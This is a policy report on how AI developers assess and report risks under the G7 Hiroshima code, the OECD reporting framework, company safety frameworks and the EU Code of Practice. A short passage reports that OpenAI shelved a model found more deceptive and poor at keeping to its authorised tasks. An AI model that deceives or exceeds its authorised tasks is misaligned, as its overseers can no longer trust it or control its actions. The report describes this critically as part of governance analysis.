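Suppose a company is preparing to release a model. In a trial, volunteers with undergraduate biology degrees plan the production of a known pathogen, half with the model and half with only an internet search. Experts grade the plans, and the group using the model does clearly better. The trial is small, and nobody made anything in a laboratory, so the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model provides meaningful help.

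Such a result matters because people do try to misuse models. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked several accounts that used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

Under Action 1, any organisation developing advanced AI systems should address the results of its testing through "appropriate mitigation" and keep a record of what it did. There is no deadline, apart from the general expectation that organisations test before release. An organisation might decide that training the model to refuse dangerous questions is enough, or that it needs to do much more, and either choice is hard to call a breach.

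Anthropic has to judge whether the model's help is "significant" and whether the weapon could cause a catastrophe. If it decides that both are true, it plans to maintain protections at least as strong as those it already uses. These include automatic filters on conversations, special access for trusted researchers, bounties for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic expects to meet its industry standard for this threshold continuously, but does not guarantee that it will.

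Anthropic publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For other models, the analysis may not appear until the company's next risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. Biological risk alone does not require a public analysis of a model used only inside the company, because the 30-day deadline for internal models covers only misalignment and automated research.

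OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. An internal safety group then reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership must find them sufficient before release. Google DeepMind would compare the model's test result with its alert threshold for the relevant capability level. If the model had reached the level itself, the company's governance body would have to approve the safety case before release.

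A company can act on a risk before it is certain of it. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

The EU Code applies if the company has signed it and its model is capable enough to count as posing systemic risk. Biological weapons are among the four specified risks, so the company cannot skip them. It has to analyse the trial's result, normally with outside evaluators, and apply its own risk tiers with a safety margin. The trial's small size is therefore a reason for caution. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not put the model on the EU market until further safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The company should send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, though a company acting in good faith may send an interim report then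 and the full one up to 15 business days later. A company that has not signed the Code still has duties under the AI Act, but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

Timing matters in this example because Action 1 lets the company decide what counts as unreasonable after seeing the result, whereas under the EU Code it has already committed to an answer.

### How twelve frameworks scored

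*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, assesses how much the frameworks of twelve developers commit them to. It scores the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and who is in charge.

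The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Inexperience explains only part of this, because a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51 percent. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20 percent and the combined best practices reached 75 percent. Companies could copy many of these practices from each other, or from banks, without any new science. For analysis and evaluation, even the combined best practices reached only 28 percent, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet does this well.

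Companies scored poorly in two areas that bear directly on Action 1. Most scored close to zero on finding risks they did not already know about, because they tested for fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25 percent on risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. Their frameworks referred to "severe" or "acceptable" risk without measurable conditions, so they largely replaced "unreasonable" with other undefined terms.

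Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Anthropic's rewrite, published after the study, moved toward this kind of comparison.

Like the grades in the AI Safety Index, the scores depend heavily on what companies put in writing, and here a promise counts even if the company ignores it. The benchmark also comes partly from SaferAI's earlier work, and another group might weight the criteria differently. That weakens the ranking more than it weakens the finding on risk tolerance, which a reader can check by looking for a number in a company's framework.

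### Two decisions in autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

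This is the kind of mitigation Action 1 calls for, and it is expensive. It also shows that thresholds for dangerous abilities are only part of how a company decides. Deception is not one of the three areas OpenAI tracks in its April 2025 framework, although a model's alignment can count there as a safeguard. The public learned that the model had failed, but could not have used those thresholds to work out beforehand how much deception would be too much.

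Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the company will "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, so doubling the rate would produce a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain in a single year.

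On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it believed, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about a trend rather than a single model. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already met the threshold by July.

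Acting on a forecast is sensible when the evidence arrives late. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is over. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Zinner points out that the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research, examine its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

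On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). He called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that only holds back a release can keep training the model and using it internally.

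Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its general promise to do so. Critics of that change can fairly object that a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days.

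## What developers report, and who checks it

A developer can carry out Action 1 without publishing anything, so the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor what companies do. The OECD created the Hiroshima reporting framework, often called HAIP after the Hiroshima AI Process. Reporting is voluntary, like the code. Organisations that take part fill in a questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

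G7 ministers promised a monitoring mechanism in their Trento Declaration of March 2024, and the OECD piloted it that summer. The OECD launched the resulting reporting framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with 39 questions in seven sections. On 28 May 2026 it launched version 2.0, which has a simpler format for small companies and matches questions to an organisation's role (OECD, 2026). For example, a company that only uses AI can skip many of the questions a model developer has to answer.

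### What the OECD checks

The OECD checks that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that the secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Instead, the organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

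A company could therefore report independent red-teaming after a contractor had tested its model for one afternoon, and the OECD would publish the report. The OECD displays a company's name and logo on its website if the company commits to the code and files a report. It warns that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

The OECD may delist an organisation that turns out to be from an ineligible jurisdiction, goes more than a year without filing, or misses a deadline for supplying further information. It may also delist one that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. Only this last ground concerns how a company actually treats risk, and the OECD's routine checks would not uncover such a breach. A journalist, researcher or employee would probably have to uncover it. Even then, the OECD need not delist the company, which would lose little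 more than its listing.

### How the questions about risk changed

In its 2024 questionnaire, *Pilot phase*, the OECD reprinted Action 1 in full and asked how each organisation identified the risks listed there. It dropped the list from the version launched in February 2025, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, and did not restore it in *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

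| Topic | 2024 pilot | February 2025 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1's seven risk areas | Full list, with a question on how the organisation identifies these risks | No list | No list; weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy appear as examples beside a tick-box |
| Unreasonable risk | How the organisation defines or classifies it | Much the same question | At what thresholds a severe risk becomes unreasonable |
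| Outside testing | A tick-box for independent external tests, and a description | Whether and how the organisation uses independent outside expertise | A tick-box for independent red-teaming, and whether a government AI institute takes part |
| Timing of tests | At which checkpoints | No question about checkpoints | Practices at six stages of the lifecycle |
| Secure environments | Yes or no, with details | When and how, if at all | A list of measures to tick, such as cutting off network access |

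The new question about thresholds is the best change. With it, the OECD comes close to asking every developer to write down its own limit, which is not part of Action 1. But an organisation without formal thresholds can describe its policies or decision process instead, so it could answer in full by saying that its safety committee decides case by case.

Dropping the list was a step backwards, because the pilot was the only version of the OECD's form that showed developers every area of Action 1. They can now answer the questions about identifying risks without mentioning disinformation, and most frontier safety frameworks already leave out discrimination and threats to democracy.

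### Who has filed

Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025 and another 31 between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere are among the developers that have filed under version 2.0. Amazon, Mistral AI and more than 50 other organisations pledged in May to do so, but fewer than half of them had a new report on the OECD's list at the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those without one. Amazon's last report dates from October 2025, so it has passed the one-year limit.

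Most of the 31 organisations are not frontier developers. They include the operator of the Paris metro, a preparatory school in Korea and several small consultancies. Totals for the whole group are therefore a poor guide to the few companies whose models raise the most serious concerns in Action 1. Nine of the organisations are French, up from none in 2025, probably because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0.

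### What the reports contain

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows that a report can be complete but contain little information. Of the eight questions on identifying and evaluating risks, Anthropic answered one with "yes" and the other seven by directing readers to its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. When asked how it defines unreasonable risk, it gave the name of a section of the hub.

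Anthropic did answer some later questions directly, explaining, for instance, that all staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy when they join. The links also led to substantial material, including the policy itself and the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes the model and its tests. But Anthropic can change its pages at any time, so a reader who follows the links today may not find what the company was reporting in April 2025.

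Other organisations wrote much more. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, reviewed the first 24 submissions and found that they ran from 9 to 60 pages. Its appendix lists Amazon's at 23 pages and Hitachi's at 18. About a third relied heavily on links. Large firms with many published documents tended to link the most, so some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave the least detail in their submissions.

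The longer reports had weaknesses too. Most organisations did not separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Thirteen organisations wrote about the whole company, one mainly about particular models, and ten mixed the two, which makes the reports hard to compare.

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of these submissions for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, so their findings rest on the organisations' own accounts. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations with highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds. Larger technology firms concentrated on systemic risks and had more advanced evaluation methods. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which helps their customers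 but not the public.

The 2026 reports are more informative about agents because the OECD now asks about them. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Sixteen explained how their risk management covers agents across the lifecycle.

Only eight developers described assessing the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, data, memory and connections to other software. This is the most worrying figure, because testing the model alone can miss dangers that come from its tools. Being small does not excuse a developer from assessing the whole system, since one of the eight is a company with fewer than ten employees. For each AI tool, that company checks which other tools the system can reach and what the system could do without a human acting.

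### Whether the reports are useful

In *Unmitigated?*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consider version 2.0 an improvement but see a basic gap in it. The OECD does not ask organisations which risks they face, or which mitigation addresses which risk. A company could report that it filters conversations, trains its staff and hires red-teamers, and readers still could not tell which of these measures, if any, addresses the risk of someone getting help with a biological weapon.

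Saeri and colleagues examined what large companies disclose about AI risks without a common reporting format. In early 2026, they collected public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and checked them for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none of these risks, as did an estimated 62 percent of the largest 1,000 (95% confidence interval 54 to 70). Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

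Those last percentages cover only the 15 of the 200 companies that developed general-purpose AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them because neither was a listed company when the researchers drew the sample. A company can also acknowledge a risk without managing it well. The finding most relevant to Action 1 is that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some mitigation but rarely connected it to a particular risk. The OECD could have corrected this with one more question. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, already requires organisations to list every control and justify including or leaving it out.

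Defenders of the framework cite its range of participants and its effects inside companies. Bogen and colleagues value having participants from model developers to telecoms operators, and think flexible questions helped to attract them. Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and got technical, legal and executive staff talking to each other. Companies can gain this benefit even if nobody reads their reports, but it is hard to measure, and the accounts of it come from people who had already chosen to take part.

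The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* describes interviews that University of Tokyo researchers held with 11 of the first 19 participants. When the researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from filing. They have a point, because a company that admits its tests for cyberattacks are weak might rank below one that keeps quiet about the same weakness.

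But this is an argument against scoring candour badly, and it does not justify vague questions. If every developer had to name the safeguard it relies on for each serious risk, silence would be as visible as an admission. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies would resist such comparisons precisely because they would expose gaps. They want organisations to state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what findings. That would help more than a ranking. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The report is nonetheless fairly hard on large developers.)

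Saeri and colleagues hope AI reporting will develop as climate reporting did, from scattered voluntary statements to legal requirements. They cite evidence that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers after the government required them to report. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because companies can measure emissions in tonnes, but there is no comparable unit for the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon.

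### Scoring the White House commitments

Outsiders have scored companies against promises that nobody was monitoring. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) assessed the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

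Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered all the risk areas in the commitment. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need in order to copy a trained model.

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, though it may have done so. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and secrecy about security can be sensible. Some high scores are generous, because companies that made no images or audio got full marks for labelling them. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement between the two scorers, and Action 1 would be at least as hard to score. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence counts as fulfilment. The OECD's questionnaire still lacks such a standard.

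### How the EU checks

The EU Code of Practice is also voluntary, but the AI Act duties it covers are legally binding. The list of signatories the European Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set these powers to start in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, so there has been little time to see how firmly the Commission will use them.

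Developers send the EU's AI Office their risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. Officials can check these, but much of the material stays confidential. Under the Hiroshima framework, anyone can read a company's answers, though no official checks them. Saeri and colleagues argue that confidential reporting should complement public disclosure without replacing it, and the two systems would work better together than either alone.

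The Hiroshima questionnaire already overlaps a good deal with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared them in June 2026. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 refer to matters the EU rules cover, and that 58 percent of those show strong or partial alignment. About 46 percent of all the questions therefore align at least partially. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can reuse much of it in a Hiroshima report.

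The reverse does not work nearly as well, because describing a practice is easier than meeting a requirement. For outside testing, a company can satisfy the OECD by ticking a box or leaving it empty, whereas a signatory of the EU Code has to find qualified evaluators or justify doing without them, and the AI Office can ask for proof. The OECD warns that taking part in its framework does not amount to compliance with any other.

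### The G7 ministers' statement of October 2026

In May 2026, G7 members agreed to keep working towards a shared understanding of how to assess AI risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological capabilities, according to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*. These are among the most dangerous risks on Action 1's list.

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, and the chair issued a statement on the safety of frontier AI. One option is to set up a high-level group of experts (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Such a group could give the G7 the technical expertise to question what developers report, if governments gave it access to the evidence and let it publish its conclusions.
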